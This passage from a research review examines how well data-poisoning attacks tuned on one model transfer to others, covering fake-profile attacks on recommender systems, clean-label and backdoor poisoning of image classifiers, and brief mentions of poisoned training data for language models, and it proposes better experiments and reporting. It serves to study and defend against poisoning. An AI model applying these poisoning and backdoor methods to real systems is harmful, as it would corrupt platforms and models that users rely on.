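The loss depends on the direction of transfer. Poison tuned on the complex linear SVM gained 12 points on the complex RBF SVM, 31 per cent of the matched attack's 39. In the other direction, the RBF poison gained 33 points on the linear SVM, more than the matched attack's 25. Simple logistic regression was the best surrogate in the table for both linear SVMs but almost useless against the RBF version.

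On the simple linear SVM, poison tuned on logistic regression gained 22 points, while poison tuned on the SVM itself gained only 5. Demontis and colleagues suggest that tuning on a smoother surrogate sometimes leads the search to better solutions. WRMF may have had a similar advantage over LightGCN as a surrogate in the 2026 recommender tests.

Complex models were easier to poison than simple ones of the same type. When the attacker had full knowledge of the victim model and 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, the error on the digits reached 30 per cent for the complex linear SVM and 6 per cent for the simple one. For the RBF SVMs, the figures were 21 and 5 per cent. Demontis and colleagues therefore advise designers to prefer strongly regularised models, which put a heavy penalty on large parameters. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González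 and colleagues, 2023) qualifies this advice. Fixing the penalty in advance can harm performance, but a penalty chosen using a small set of trusted data helps to dampen poisoning. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which concerns poisoned reasoning examples for language models, attacks succeeded more often on larger models and after more training.

Test-time attacks, which alter the input to a trained classifier rather than its training data, transferred better on average when they were built on simple surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that image classifiers trained to resist such attacks made better surrogates than ordinary ones, for transfer both within and between two families of neural network.

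For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues recommend a surrogate regularised about as strongly as the victim. Their digit results only partly fit this advice. Attacks built on complex SVMs transferred better on average than those built on simple ones, but for logistic regression the attacks built on the simple version transferred better. On the face data, they found no significant difference between simple and complex surrogates.

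None of the poison had much effect on neural networks, and it had almost none on random forests. Demontis and colleagues had no gradient-based poisoning attack for either model, so nobody knows how much more damage an attack tuned to it would have done. Random forests may resist poison in general, or all eight surrogates may have been poorly aligned with them.

### How well alignment predicts the loss

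Alignment predicted the damage from mismatched poison much less well than the formula suggests. Demontis and colleagues compared alignment with the ratio of the victim's error under the mismatched attack to its error under an attack with full knowledge. The correlation was 0.31 on both the digits and the faces, so alignment accounted for about a tenth of the variation. For test-time attacks, the correlation was 0.91 on the digits and 0.69 on a dataset of Android apps, some of them malicious.

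Part of the weakness may come from the error ratio, which doesn't subtract the errors the victim makes without an attack. With 10 per cent poison, the simple linear SVM's error was 7 per cent under the attack with full knowledge and 4 per cent with no attack. An attack that added no errors would therefore score 57 per cent on this victim, but only 12 per cent on the complex linear SVM, whose error under attack was 33 per cent. The share of effect kept would be zero in both cases. The approximation behind the formula is also less reliable for poisoning, because the attacker moves the examples a long way and the victim retrains on all of them at once.

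Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on alignment even for test-time attacks. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, alignment had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the damage to other models, which could easily be chance with so few pairs of models. The attacks also affected two victim models for which alignment was no better than for random directions. The study later concluded that the pattern it was trying to explain came from the way a surrogate had been fitted, so there may have been no real difference for alignment to predict.

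*The Scissors Effect* (2026) studied resizing the image during the attack, a common technique for improving transfer. For all eight pairs of models, how well the two models' gradients aligned at the unaltered image did not predict which images the technique would succeed or fail on. Measurements at every step of the attack gave a different result. An attack takes many steps, and two gradients that agree at the start may soon diverge.

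These results are consistent with the formula, which is correct for one small step, but they show that a single measurement of alignment has limited use in predicting the effect of a complete attack.

### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker slightly alters some training images but leaves their labels correct. The feature collision attack makes the altered images resemble a chosen target image in the network's internal representation, so that the trained network gives the target their label. The convex polytope attack surrounds the target's representation with those of several altered images. Two backdoor attacks instead cause the network to misclassify any image that carries a small patch.

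The researchers first recreated each attack's original conditions, then changed one component. Each figure is the percentage of 100 trials in which the attack succeeded, with a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Normalisation and augmentation, Adam | 42 | 37 | not tested | not tested |
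| Normalisation and augmentation, SGD | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4 | 88 (as original) | 80 | 18 |
| Victim unlike the surrogate | 4 | 16 | 86 (as original) | 2 |
| Network first trained on other images | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |

Augmentation randomly flips and crops the training images, and normalisation rescales their pixel values. Together, these routine steps cut the success of the feature collision and convex polytope attacks by more than half, even with the original optimiser, Adam. The attacker's model and the victim apparently shared the new settings in these tests. If so, the drop shows that ordinary training practice makes a network harder to poison, but it does not measure the effect of an attacker guessing the settings wrong.

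Schwarzschild and colleagues write that training with SGD makes models significantly harder to poison. Switching from Adam to SGD reduced the success rate of convex polytope from 37 to 12 per cent (the paper's text gives 19 per cent for SGD, but its table gives 12). The success rate of feature collision rose from 42 to 51 per cent, a difference within chance. The optimiser alone can therefore change an attack's success a great deal, though its effect depends on the attack. The comparison of WRMF+ALS with WRMF+SGD could not isolate the optimiser's effect because the gradient changed too.

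*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) reports a similar dependence on training settings in image generators that learn a new concept from a few pictures. High learning rates and longer training improved learning from clean pictures and from one kind of poisoned picture, but worsened it for two other kinds.

The two rows on architecture can help show whether an attack weakened because the victim was hard to poison or because it differed from the surrogate. Feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor were first tested on versions of AlexNet, an older network, and later on ResNet-18. The row for a victim unlike the surrogate uses poison made on AlexNet. The row above it appears to use poison made on ResNet-18 itself, since the researchers report it separately. On that reading, the hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69 to 18 per cent because ResNet-18 was harder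 to poison, and from 18 to 2 because of the mismatch. On the same reading, the mismatch caused none of feature collision's fall from 92 to 4 per cent, since the matched attack did no better, although that drop alone would look like a severe failure of transfer.

### The common benchmark and training from scratch

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested the attacks under the same rules. In one test, the victim kept a network already trained on clean images and trained only a final layer on the poisoned data. The attacker had a ResNet-18, and the victim used either that network or one of two others, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. Bullseye polytope, a later variant of convex polytope, succeeded in 85 per cent of trials on the ResNet-18 and in 8.5 per cent on the other two networks. On a second image dataset, the success rates were 100 and 10.5 per cent.

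*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the benchmark as evidence that attacks made on a surrogate become much less effective on other models. Mismatch between models very likely causes some of this drop, but the benchmark's transfer test included no attacks tuned on VGG11 or MobileNetV2, so it can't show how much.

Tuning the attack on several architectures at once, a remedy Tang and colleagues also proposed for recommenders, reduced the drop in success on unknown networks. With 250 poisoned images, ordinary feature collision succeeded in 93 per cent of trials on the known network and 17 per cent on unknown ones. The version tuned on several networks succeeded in 79 and 69 per cent, respectively. This gain is less impressive if the surrogates included the victims' own architectures.

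When the victim trained the whole network from scratch on the first dataset, feature collision, convex polytope and bullseye polytope each succeeded in at most 3 per cent of trials on every architecture. These attacks require the attacker to know how the finished network will represent the target image, and training from scratch creates a new representation. On the second dataset, however, where attacker and victim both used VGG16, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44 per cent of trials, compared with 4 per cent for feature collision and none for convex polytope. Witches' Brew, which designs the poison to steer training towards mislabelling the target, did better than the other three attacks on the first dataset. With poison made on ResNet-18, it succeeded in 45 per cent of trials on ResNet-18, 25 per cent on MobileNetV2 and 8 per cent on VGG11.

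Xu and colleagues later ran the same attack on VGG-13, a slightly deeper relative of VGG11, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. For images of medium difficulty, the attack succeeded in 97 per cent of trials with one choice of wrong label and 78 per cent with another. The attack can therefore work on VGG networks, and the mismatch between models probably explains much of the fall to 8 per cent, although the two studies trained their victim models for different lengths of time.

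The choice of target images also matters. On pictures of aeroplanes, Xu and colleagues found an average success rate of 79 per cent, but the attack succeeded every time in 59 per cent of cases and less than 40 per cent of the time in 17 per cent of them. They could predict much of this variation from clean training alone. Images that a network classified correctly throughout training, across 100 runs with different starting values, were the hardest to poison. The success rate was 47 per cent for such aeroplanes and 94 per cent for those the network classified least reliably. This prediction method failed on a dataset with fewer images per class. An average drop in transfer could therefore hide the fact that an attack keeps its full effect on some targets and loses it entirely on others.

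The size of the dataset also changes the result, even if the percentage of poison stays the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison at 1 per cent and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100 to 26 per cent, while feature collision's rose from 46 to 78 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) makes a related claim about language models. A budget of 1 per cent of users may therefore have different effects on recommender datasets of different sizes.

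### From image labels to recommendation lists

The product of sensitivity and alignment should help with recommenders too, because it doesn't require the surrogate and victim to have comparable parameters. WRMF and NCF, for example, have different parameters but train on the same table of fake clicks. A researcher could calculate how each model's attack loss responds to every entry in that table and compare the results. For ItemCF, which has no training loss, the researcher could change one entry at a time and record the effect. This comparison avoids the main difficulty with SharpAP's bound, but it requires access to the victim, which researchers studying transfer can have and an attacker may not.

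But fake profiles are discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, while an account either clicks an item or doesn't, and the budget limits the number of clicks. The attacker therefore needs a surrogate that identifies the right items, and the cosine between the surrogate's and victim's gradients may be a poor guide to that. Suppose the surrogate's gradient for two items is (4, 3) and the victim's is (3, 4). The cosine is 0.96. If the attacker can add only one click and uses the surrogate to choose, they pick the first item and gain 3 units on the victim, which is 75 per cent of the 4 they could have gained from the second. Demontis and colleagues tested binary features in the Android data, but only for test-time attacks.

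The classifiers' results on variability may not carry over to recommenders. Demontis and colleagues found that $V$ mattered less than alignment for poisoning, and attribute this to the stable loss of most of their surrogates. Training their SVM, logistic and ridge surrogates doesn't involve the many separate local minima of matrix factorisation, so starting values matter little. A recommender learns a vector for every user and item, and Gabbolini and colleagues found that these vectors can change considerably when only the starting values change. For a retrained victim, He and colleagues list starting values, training algorithms and architectures together as sources of uncertainty. Variation between copies of the surrogate could therefore account for more of the attack's loss of effect in recommenders than it did in these classifiers.

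In the benchmark's first test, the attacker could aim at a target whose representation was fixed before any poison was added. WRMF instead learns the target item's vector from the clicks on it, including fake ones. This resembles training from scratch, where most of the image attacks failed. But a rarely clicked item can get most of its clicks from fake accounts, which gives a recommender's attacker more control over the target's representation than a few altered images give over a network trained on 50,000 images.

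The effect of augmentation on classifiers doesn't reliably carry over to recommenders either. The recommender closest to an augmented classifier is SGL, which trains on altered versions of the click data. In the 2026 tests by Xie and colleagues, RevAdv gained a third as many points on SGL as on LightGCN with the MovieLens data, but about the same number on both with Gowalla.

A classifier's answer changes when one class outscores another, but a target item must outscore enough rivals to enter a list of 10 or 20. Demontis and colleagues' formula predicts only the change in loss, so a well-aligned poison could change the loss without raising the hit ratio. A test of alignment on recommenders would therefore need to measure both the change in the attacker's loss and the hit ratio.

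## Which explanations fit the results

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why fake profiles lose effect on a new model, but few experiments can distinguish between them. The table lists the main experiments in which researchers tuned poison on one model and tried it on others, with two studies of classifiers at the end. The "matched attack" column lists the victim models on which the researchers also ran a matched attack.

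| Study | Surrogate | Victims | Matched attack | Gain on the other models | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 2018 | Random walk on a graph | Random walk, matrix factorisation | Random walk | Smaller on MovieLens, larger on Amazon | Ratings per item |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | User-based filtering | User-based, BPR, NCF | User-based | Smaller on MovieLens, larger on FilmTrust and Amazon | Perhaps the choice of targets |
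| Tang and colleagues, 2020 | WRMF, ItemAE | WRMF, ItemAE, NCF, Mult-VAE, CML, ItemCF | WRMF, ItemAE | Loss in both matched comparisons, otherwise smaller or larger | Solver and gradient, in one WRMF attack |
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | NeuMF | NeuMF with a different number of layers | Original depth | Similar in most tests, much smaller in a few | Clean hit ratio |
| Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025 | WRMF | WRMF, ItemAE, Mult-VAE | WRMF | Smaller or larger, depending on data and budget | Learning rate and batch size |
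| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | DeepCoNN++ | DeepCoNN++, DeepCoNN, WRMF, NCF, LightGCN | DeepCoNN++ | Smaller | Use of review text |
| Xie and colleagues, 2026 | WRMF, LightGCN | WRMF, BPR, LightGCN, SGL, SimGCL | WRMF, LightGCN | Loss in all ten matched comparisons without SharpAP, otherwise smaller or larger | Target items, between runs |
| Demontis and colleagues, 2019 | Eight classifiers | Thirteen classifiers | The eight surrogates | Smaller or larger | Strength of the penalty on large parameters |
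| Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020 | Several neural networks | Several neural networks | Some | Mostly smaller | One part of training at a time |

The results could reflect differences in model structure or training, the victim model's susceptibility to poisoning, or the choice of data and target items. More than one of these can affect the same experiment.

### Differences in structure

If differences in model structure cause the loss, an attack should lose more of its effect the less the victim resembles the surrogate. Xie and colleagues give this explanation, and their ten matched comparisons are the best support for it. NCF's very small gain on popular venues in 2020 also fits this explanation, if its neural network counts as a large difference from WRMF.

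ItemCF doesn't fit, because it has no vectors yet gained most from the WRMF-tuned profiles in 2020. LightGCN and SGL don't fit either, since they gained more than WRMF on Gowalla in 2026. Tang and colleagues included CML to test whether it matters if a victim scores items by distance instead of inner product, and it made little difference. They suggest that the fake users pull the target towards real users, which shrinks both the angle and the distance between their vectors.

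A test of IndirectAD, which links the target to an easier "trigger" item, also counts against a simple structural explanation. Wang, Mao and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the trigger on Amazon Books. The first compared how highly the intended users and everyone else ranked each item, and the second measured how easily the attacker could promote each item on WRMF. If the second method had exploited peculiarities of WRMF, it should have helped mainly there. With the larger budget, it raised the hit ratio from 0.53 to 1.14 per cent on WRMF, from 0.50 to 0.76 on ItemAE and from 0.26 to 0.76 on Mult-VAE. The proportional improvement was largest on Mult-VAE, although these percentages represent only a few users.

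The structural explanation also lacks a measure of how different two models are. BPR has the same scoring rule as WRMF but a different loss, while ItemAE has a similar loss but computes its item vectors with a network. Someone who has already seen the results can call either one closer to WRMF, so the explanation can be made to fit almost any outcome.

A better test would change one component at a time. LightGCN without its averaging layers is ordinary matrix factorisation, so a researcher could get from WRMF to SGL in three steps: replace the loss with BPR's, add graph averaging, then add contrastive learning. The researcher would keep the vector length and optimiser the same and tune a separate attack to the model at each step. If structure is the cause, profiles tuned to WRMF should keep a smaller share of their effect after each step.

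### Training settings

An attack can lose effect even when the attacker guesses the type of model correctly, because the platform trains it differently. Fang and colleagues found this in 2018 when they changed the restart probability of their random walk. With classifiers, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that changing the optimiser alone can greatly affect an attack's success. But some settings hardly matter, since Huang and colleagues changed the model's depth and saw almost no difference for random films on MovieLens.

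The explanation for the weak WRMF+ALS attack of 2020 is less certain, because the attack differed from WRMF+SGD in both solver and gradient. In the same paper, Tang and colleagues ran the ItemAE attack once with the direct effect alone and once with a gradient that also went back through the last tenth of training. In most cases on Gowalla, the fuller gradient neither strengthened the attack nor improved its transfer. If the same were true of WRMF, the solver would be the likelier cause. But the fuller gradient did help ItemAE considerably on a small synthetic dataset, and the partial gradient for WRMF may leave out more of what matters than the one for ItemAE does.

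The effect of training settings can also be mistaken for the effect of model structure. In the IndirectAD tests, the WRMF victim used the same settings as the surrogate, including a learning rate of 0.01. ItemAE and Mult-VAE used 0.001, and Mult-VAE trained on batches half the size. This is normal practice because different models often need different settings, but it means the WRMF victim shared both the surrogate's structure and its settings, while the other victims shared neither.

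To isolate the effect of training settings, researchers could keep the model type fixed, retrain the victim with a different optimiser, penalty or number of training steps, and tune an attack to each version. They should also include a victim that differs from the surrogate only in its random starting values. Any effect the attack loses on that victim would be lost even if the attacker guessed every setting correctly.

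### Susceptibility of the victim

Some models may be easier to poison than others. If so, they should have the largest gains whichever model the attacker tuned on, and even without tuning.

Xie and colleagues' results for ten attacks without SharpAP come close to this pattern within each dataset. On Gowalla, nine of the ten attacks had their largest gain in percentage points, or tied for it, on LightGCN. These nine include the attacks that fill profiles with random or popular items, which use no surrogate. On MovieLens, all ten attacks gained more on WRMF than on BPR, LightGCN or SGL. (SimGCL's clean hit ratio there is in doubt.) The untuned attacks gained too little on MovieLens to show much by themselves, and all ten gains for a model are measured from the same clean figure, so an error in that figure would shift them all. Even so, WRMF's lead on MovieLens can't be taken as a measure of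 overfitting. When the attacker tuned on LightGCN instead, three of the five attacks still gained more on WRMF than on LightGCN, though two of those leads were under 0.1 points.

*Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019) also found that BPR with matrix factorisation was less affected than other recommenders by several types of hand-written attack, across classes of user. The attacks' small gains on BPR in 2026 seem to confirm this. But adding SharpAP more than tripled RevAdv's gain on BPR with the MovieLens data, so a model that barely responds to several attacks may still be vulnerable to a better one.

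The ItemCF results are a problem for this explanation too. Tang and colleagues report that attacks in the 2020 experiment generally lost much of their impact on ItemCF, with WRMF+SGD as the exception. If any poison could move ItemCF easily, the other attacks should also have done well there, so something about the WRMF+SGD profiles in particular must have made them effective against it.

To measure how susceptible a model is to poisoning, researchers need attacks that don't rely on a surrogate of a different type. They could plant the same untuned profiles in every victim model, then test each model with an attack tuned to its own algorithm. A model strongly affected by both attacks would be easy to poison in general. If only the tuned attack worked, the model would be vulnerable to attackers who knew its algorithm but fairly safe from those who didn't.

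### Data and target items

If the data or the targets affect some models differently from others, changing them should change how the victim models rank by the attack's effect. The 2020 experiment shows this. The table shows how many percentage points the WRMF-tuned attack added to HR@50 for targets at four levels of popularity.

| Target venues, by number of clicks | WRMF | NCF | CML | ItemAE | ItemCF | Mult-VAE |
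|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 3.91 | 0.77 | 4.36 | 2.25 | 10.56 | 7.25 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 2.45 | 2.90 | 2.31 | 0.86 | 5.89 | 1.46 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 2.17 | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.47 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Bottom half | 1.78 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 0.89 |

NCF gained least for the most popular venues but more than WRMF for the next group, so its apparent resistance depended on the targets. The bottom two rows share the same order, which is roughly what the structural explanation predicts. WRMF gained most, followed by NCF, which contains matrix factorisation, and then CML, which also gives every user and item a vector. ItemCF and Mult-VAE, which have no stored user vectors, gained least. For the most popular venues, however, ItemCF and Mult-VAE gained most, so the structural explanation works quite well for obscure targets but fails for popular ones.

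IndirectAD shows a similar reversal. On Amazon Books, with the larger budget and a random third of users as the audience, the attack gained most on Mult-VAE, out of three victim models, for targets between the 75th and 95th percentiles. It gained least on Mult-VAE at the other three levels. The order also changed with list length. For the same targets, the attack reached 0.50 per cent of users on Mult-VAE and 0.28 per cent on ItemAE with lists of 20, but 0.68 per cent on Mult-VAE and 0.81 per cent on ItemAE with lists of 50.

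In *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*, Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) studied how the data affects an attack's success. They took samples of different sizes and densities from three datasets and ran six hand-written attacks on three recommenders: user neighbours, item neighbours and SVD, a form of matrix factorisation. They ran 97,200 simulations, an average of 1,800 for each combination of dataset, attack and recommender. For each combination, they tried to predict the rise in hit ratio from six properties of the data, such as its density and how unequally the ratings were spread over items.

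The six properties accounted for more than 65 per cent of the variation, and more than 85 per cent with SVD on Yelp reviews. Attacks had less effect on denser data and more effect when there were many users per item, perhaps because the target item then has fewer items to outrank. Xie and colleagues suggest much the same reason why, in their own results, extra fake accounts helped attacks more on MovieLens, with its 3,232 films, than on Gowalla, with its 14,007 venues.

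Deldjoo and colleagues fitted a separate prediction for each recommender, so the 65 per cent figure describes how much one recommender's response varies with the data. It doesn't directly measure how recommenders rank against each other, so it doesn't show that data explain most transfer loss. Deldjoo and colleagues also found that the unequal spread of ratings mattered mostly for SVD, on two of the datasets, which is a better sign that data affect some models more than others.

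An attack's effect can also depend on who sees the recommendations. *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* found that highly active users were less affected than slightly active ones on MovieLens, but more affected on Yelp.

Differences in data can't explain the losses in the matched comparisons, because only the surrogate changed while the dataset and the victim stayed the same. To measure the role of data, researchers could thin one dataset to several densities, draw targets from a fixed range of popularity and retune every attack at each density. If density changed which victims were affected most, but not the share of its effect that each attack kept when transferred, the data would be acting through the victims' susceptibility.

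### One measurement and two unknowns

Demontis and colleagues' product of sensitivity and alignment needs a third factor here, because some surrogates are easier to tune on than others. This gives a rough model of the gain on victim $v$ from poison tuned on surrogate $s$:

$$G_{sv}\approx q_s\,S_v\,R_{sv}$$

Here $q_s$ is how good the surrogate is for tuning the attack, $S_v$ is how susceptible the victim is, and $R_{sv}$ is the fit between the two, which equals 1 when they match. Training settings and data can change all three factors.

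When researchers plant one set of profiles in many victims, $q_s$ stays the same, but each victim adds one measurement and two unknowns, its susceptibility $S_v$ and the structural term $R_{sv}$. Adding victims therefore doesn't help separate structure from susceptibility, but a matched attack on the same victim does.

### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment would test every combination of surrogate type, victim type and training settings. Four model types and two sets of training settings give eight possible surrogates and eight possible victims, or 64 combinations. The surrogate and victim match in both type and settings in eight of these, only in type in another eight, only in settings in 24, and in neither in the remaining 24.

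Every combination in a given run should use the same target items, budget and clean data, so that a popular target can't make one surrogate look better than another. Each victim also needs a clean run and a run with untuned profiles. Ten repetitions would then require 800 trained victims. If each attack retrains its surrogate 50 times, tuning on the eight surrogates would take 4,000 training runs over ten repetitions. That is a lot of computing, but the models in these studies are small. ItemCF would be awkward to include as a surrogate because it has no training loss to differentiate through, and using a different search method for it would add another difference between the attacks.

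Suppose that, under one set of training settings, three model types give these gains in percentage points. The numbers are invented.

| Tuned on | Victim A | Victim B | Victim C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 2.4 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| C | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Column B has the largest number in every row, so B is the most susceptible victim. Row C has the smallest number in every column, so C is a poor model to tune on. The diagonal holds the matched attacks, and comparing each with the other attacks in its column shows the effect of mismatch. On A and B, the matched attack is the strongest of the three. On C it is the weakest, which makes it look as if tuning on the wrong model helps.

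In fact, every mismatched attack in this example has a fit of 0.6, and the matched attack on C is weak only because C is a poor surrogate. Multiplying the shares of effect kept in both directions between two models removes that distortion:

$$M_{AC}=\sqrt{\frac{G_{AC}}{G_{CC}}\times\frac{G_{CA}}{G_{AA}}}=\sqrt{\frac{1.2}{1.0}\times\frac{1.2}{4.0}}=0.6$$

The separate shares are 120 and 30 per cent. The quality of each surrogate and the susceptibility of each victim appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. The other two pairs also give 0.6. With real data, the values would differ between pairs, and the structural explanation predicts lower values for less similar models.

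A change in training settings could also weaken an attack, even if the model stays the same. If poison tuned on A gained 3.2 points on a version of A with a different optimiser, and an attack retuned for that version gained 4.0, the change of optimiser would have reduced the gain by 20 per cent. Repeating the experiment with popular and unpopular targets would show whether popularity changes the columns, the diagonal or both.

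Xie and colleagues have already run a small part of this design, tuning five attacks on both WRMF and LightGCN and testing each version on both. The average gain was 1.25 points when the surrogate matched the victim and 1.00 when it didn't. Grouped by victim, the average gain was 1.26 points on WRMF and 0.99 on LightGCN. For this pair, the choice of victim mattered about as much as whether the surrogate matched it.

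The combined measure $M$ is 67 per cent for RevAdv and between 78 and 89 per cent for the other four attacks. With SharpAP added, it is between 96 and 105 per cent, excluding RevAdv, whose duplicate figures are doubtful. This suggests that SharpAP removed nearly all the loss from mismatch between these two models, and that the remaining uneven shares reflect WRMF's advantage as a surrogate. The gains are small and vary between runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The same calculation reconciles two classifier results that seem to conflict. Poison transferred between the complex linear and RBF support vector machines kept 31 per cent of its effect in one direction and 132 per cent in the other, which combine to 64 per cent.

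## How attack results should be reported

Few researchers can run the full factorial experiment, but any paper on a poisoning attack can give readers enough detail to see how far its result extends. Most of that detail takes a sentence or a few extra training runs. Without it, readers can draw wrong conclusions from many of the published results.

### Surrogates, victims and averages

A paper should name both the surrogate and the victim beside every result. Otherwise readers may mistake an attack whose surrogate matches the victim for evidence of transfer. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) compares eight attacks on three datasets but doesn't name the victim model in its main table or the discussion of it. In that comparison, the 2020 attack by Tang and colleagues raised the top-50 hit ratio on MovieLens-1M from 2.97 to 4.59 per cent, but readers can't tell from the table whether the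 surrogate matched the victim.

When a study tests several models, the clearest format is a grid with a row for each surrogate and a column for each victim. Including matched attacks, which are tuned on the victim itself, keeps readers from mistaking a victim's resistance to poisoning for a failure of transfer. Researchers who can't tune an attack on every victim can run matched attacks only on those for which they claim a loss of effect, and plant untuned profiles in every victim's training data.

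An attack's average effect across victim recommenders can also mislead. The library ShillingREC, released with *Towards Robust Recommendation*, comes with a test of four attacks on four recommenders. One attack, AUSH, uses a neural network to generate fake profiles that resemble real ones, while another, bandwagon, fills them with popular items. The table shows the change in top-50 hit ratio on MovieLens-1M, in percentage points, where MF is matrix factorisation. The averages and medians are calculated from the published figures.

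| Attack | MF | NeuMF | LightGCN | SGL | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random profiles | −0.05 | 2.09 | −0.13 | −0.64 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Bandwagon | −0.56 | 1.08 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| AUSH | 43.80 | 4.21 | −0.29 | 0.07 | 11.95 | 2.14 |
| RevAdv | −0.14 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

AUSH's average gain is 16 times RevAdv's, yet RevAdv did better on both LightGCN and SGL. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that AUSH is the greater threat to all four models. The median alone would hide that AUSH reached nearly half the users of one model. A paper should therefore give the average, the median and the results for the most and least affected models. The largest gain matters most to a defender, and the smallest best tests a claim that an attack works on any recommender.

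The victim models should also come from different families. Ma, Wang and Li's *ARLib*, an open library of attacks, lists ten recommenders, six of them graph models. An attack that worked only on graph models could therefore succeed on most of the list. The list also omits ItemCF and Mult-VAE, the two models on which WRMF-tuned profiles gained most for popular venues in 2020.

### Baselines, targets and repeated runs

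Every gain should be reported with the clean hit ratio and in both percentage points and relative terms, so that readers don't mistake a few extra users for a large effect. *Band Together* (2026), a study of attacks that alter items' images or text after training, reports a relative gain alongside the hit ratio. A relative gain is undefined, however, when the clean hit ratio is zero, as it was in the ShillingREC test on CiaoDVD, a small set of film ratings, where neither LightGCN nor SGL recommended the target items to any user before the attack.

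Untuned profiles are a useful second baseline. On CiaoDVD, AUSH put targets in the top 50 for 98.9 per cent of NeuMF's users, but random profiles did exactly as well, so the result is not evidence that tuning helped. Neither attack put a target in anyone's top ten. A paper that reported only one of these list lengths would make both attacks look either almost completely effective or useless.

The length of the recommendation list can also reverse which of two attacks does better. In RecAD's test on Amazon games, the Legup attack got the promoted item into the top ten for 18.5 per cent of users, compared with 5.8 per cent for the AUSH attack. In the top 50, AUSH reached 43.9 per cent of users and Legup 22.9 per cent.

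Researchers should report results for popular and unpopular targets separately. Otherwise, a model may look resistant only because of the targets chosen, as NCF did in 2020. Researchers should also use the same targets throughout a comparison, so that an attack does not look stronger just because its targets were easy. *PACT* (2026), which tests a defence against promotional rewriting of news articles, uses the same 300 target articles for all attacks, defences and recommenders, and excludes them from the attack's training data.

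Papers should report the attack budget as a number of accounts, a percentage of real users and a number of clicks per account. ShillingREC's fake accounts equalled 20 per cent of the users in the training data, 20 times the proportion in the main Gowalla and MovieLens experiments. A reader who misses this might expect the same damage from an attack with far fewer accounts. Tests at several budgets also show whether an attack's advantage over others depends on having many accounts.

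Researchers need to both disclose and vary their training settings, or readers may attribute a difference to a model's structure when it came from the optimiser. Shared software makes disclosure easier. ShillingREC logs the parameters of each run, and RecAD loads default settings unless the user changes them. But experiments that all use the same defaults, however many there are, show only how the attack works under those defaults.

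Repeated runs help readers distinguish transfer loss from noise if the paper states how many runs there were, what changed between them and what the plus-or-minus figure means. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) sets a good example by plotting the average over ten data splits and attacks, with lines for the minimum and maximum. That range tends to widen with more runs, while the standard error shrinks, so readers need to know the number of runs to interpret either.

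The time of measurement also matters. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* that poisoned data may become diluted as a platform collects new data and updates its model. A hit ratio measured just after one retraining doesn't show that the effect lasts.

### What the attacker knew

Labels such as "white-box" are a poor substitute for a description of what the attacker knows. RecAD classes the random-profile attack as white-box, while Ma and colleagues class it as black-box. RecAD also labels the WGAN attack "white-box" in one table and "gray-box" in another. Random profiles require no inside information about the platform, but a reader who saw only the "white-box" label could conclude that they do.

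*Towards Robust Recommendation* has a better format. Its table of attacks has separate columns for knowledge of the data, the type of recommender and the model's parameters, and another for whether the attack uses a surrogate. The table would cover most remaining cases with two more columns, one for the share of the data the attacker had and one for whether the attacker could see the platform's recommendations. The share matters because RecAD compares attackers who have all the data with others who have 20 per cent of it.

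### A headline rewritten

Suppose a paper announces that its attack "raises exposure by 30%". A version limited to what the researchers tested might read as follows, with all details invented:

> On MovieLens-1M, 60 fake accounts (1 per cent of users, 38 films each) raised the share of real users who had at least one of five randomly drawn target films in their top 20 from 5.0 to 6.5 per cent. The attacker had all the click data and tuned the profiles on WRMF, which was also the model under attack. The figures are averages over ten runs, each with new targets and starting values, and the standard deviation of the gain was 0.3 points. On BPR, LightGCN, Mult-VAE and ItemCF, the same profiles raised the share by between 0.2 and 1.8 points (mean 0.8, median 0.6). Attacks tuned on BPR and LightGCN raised it by 1.0 and 2.2 points on those models. No system filtered out suspicious accounts.

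The 30 per cent figure is still correct, since 1.5 is 30 per cent of 5.0. But readers now know that it means 15 more users in every thousand on the model the attacker guessed correctly, and that the gain on most other models was much smaller. They also have no reason to apply the figure to a shop with a million products or a platform that deletes suspicious accounts.

### What the shared libraries support

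Three open libraries already contain most of the software needed for such tests.

| Library | Attacks | Recommenders | Support for transfer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecAD | Seven: random, average, segment, bandwagon, AUSH, AIA (the 2020 attack by Tang and colleagues), Legup | MF, LightGCN, NCF | Users choose attack and victim separately |
| ARLib | Fourteen, including random, bandwagon, AUSH, RAPU, PoisonRec and CLeaR | GMF, WRMF, NCF, SSL4Rec and six graph models | Users choose attack and victim separately, but no transfer test is listed |
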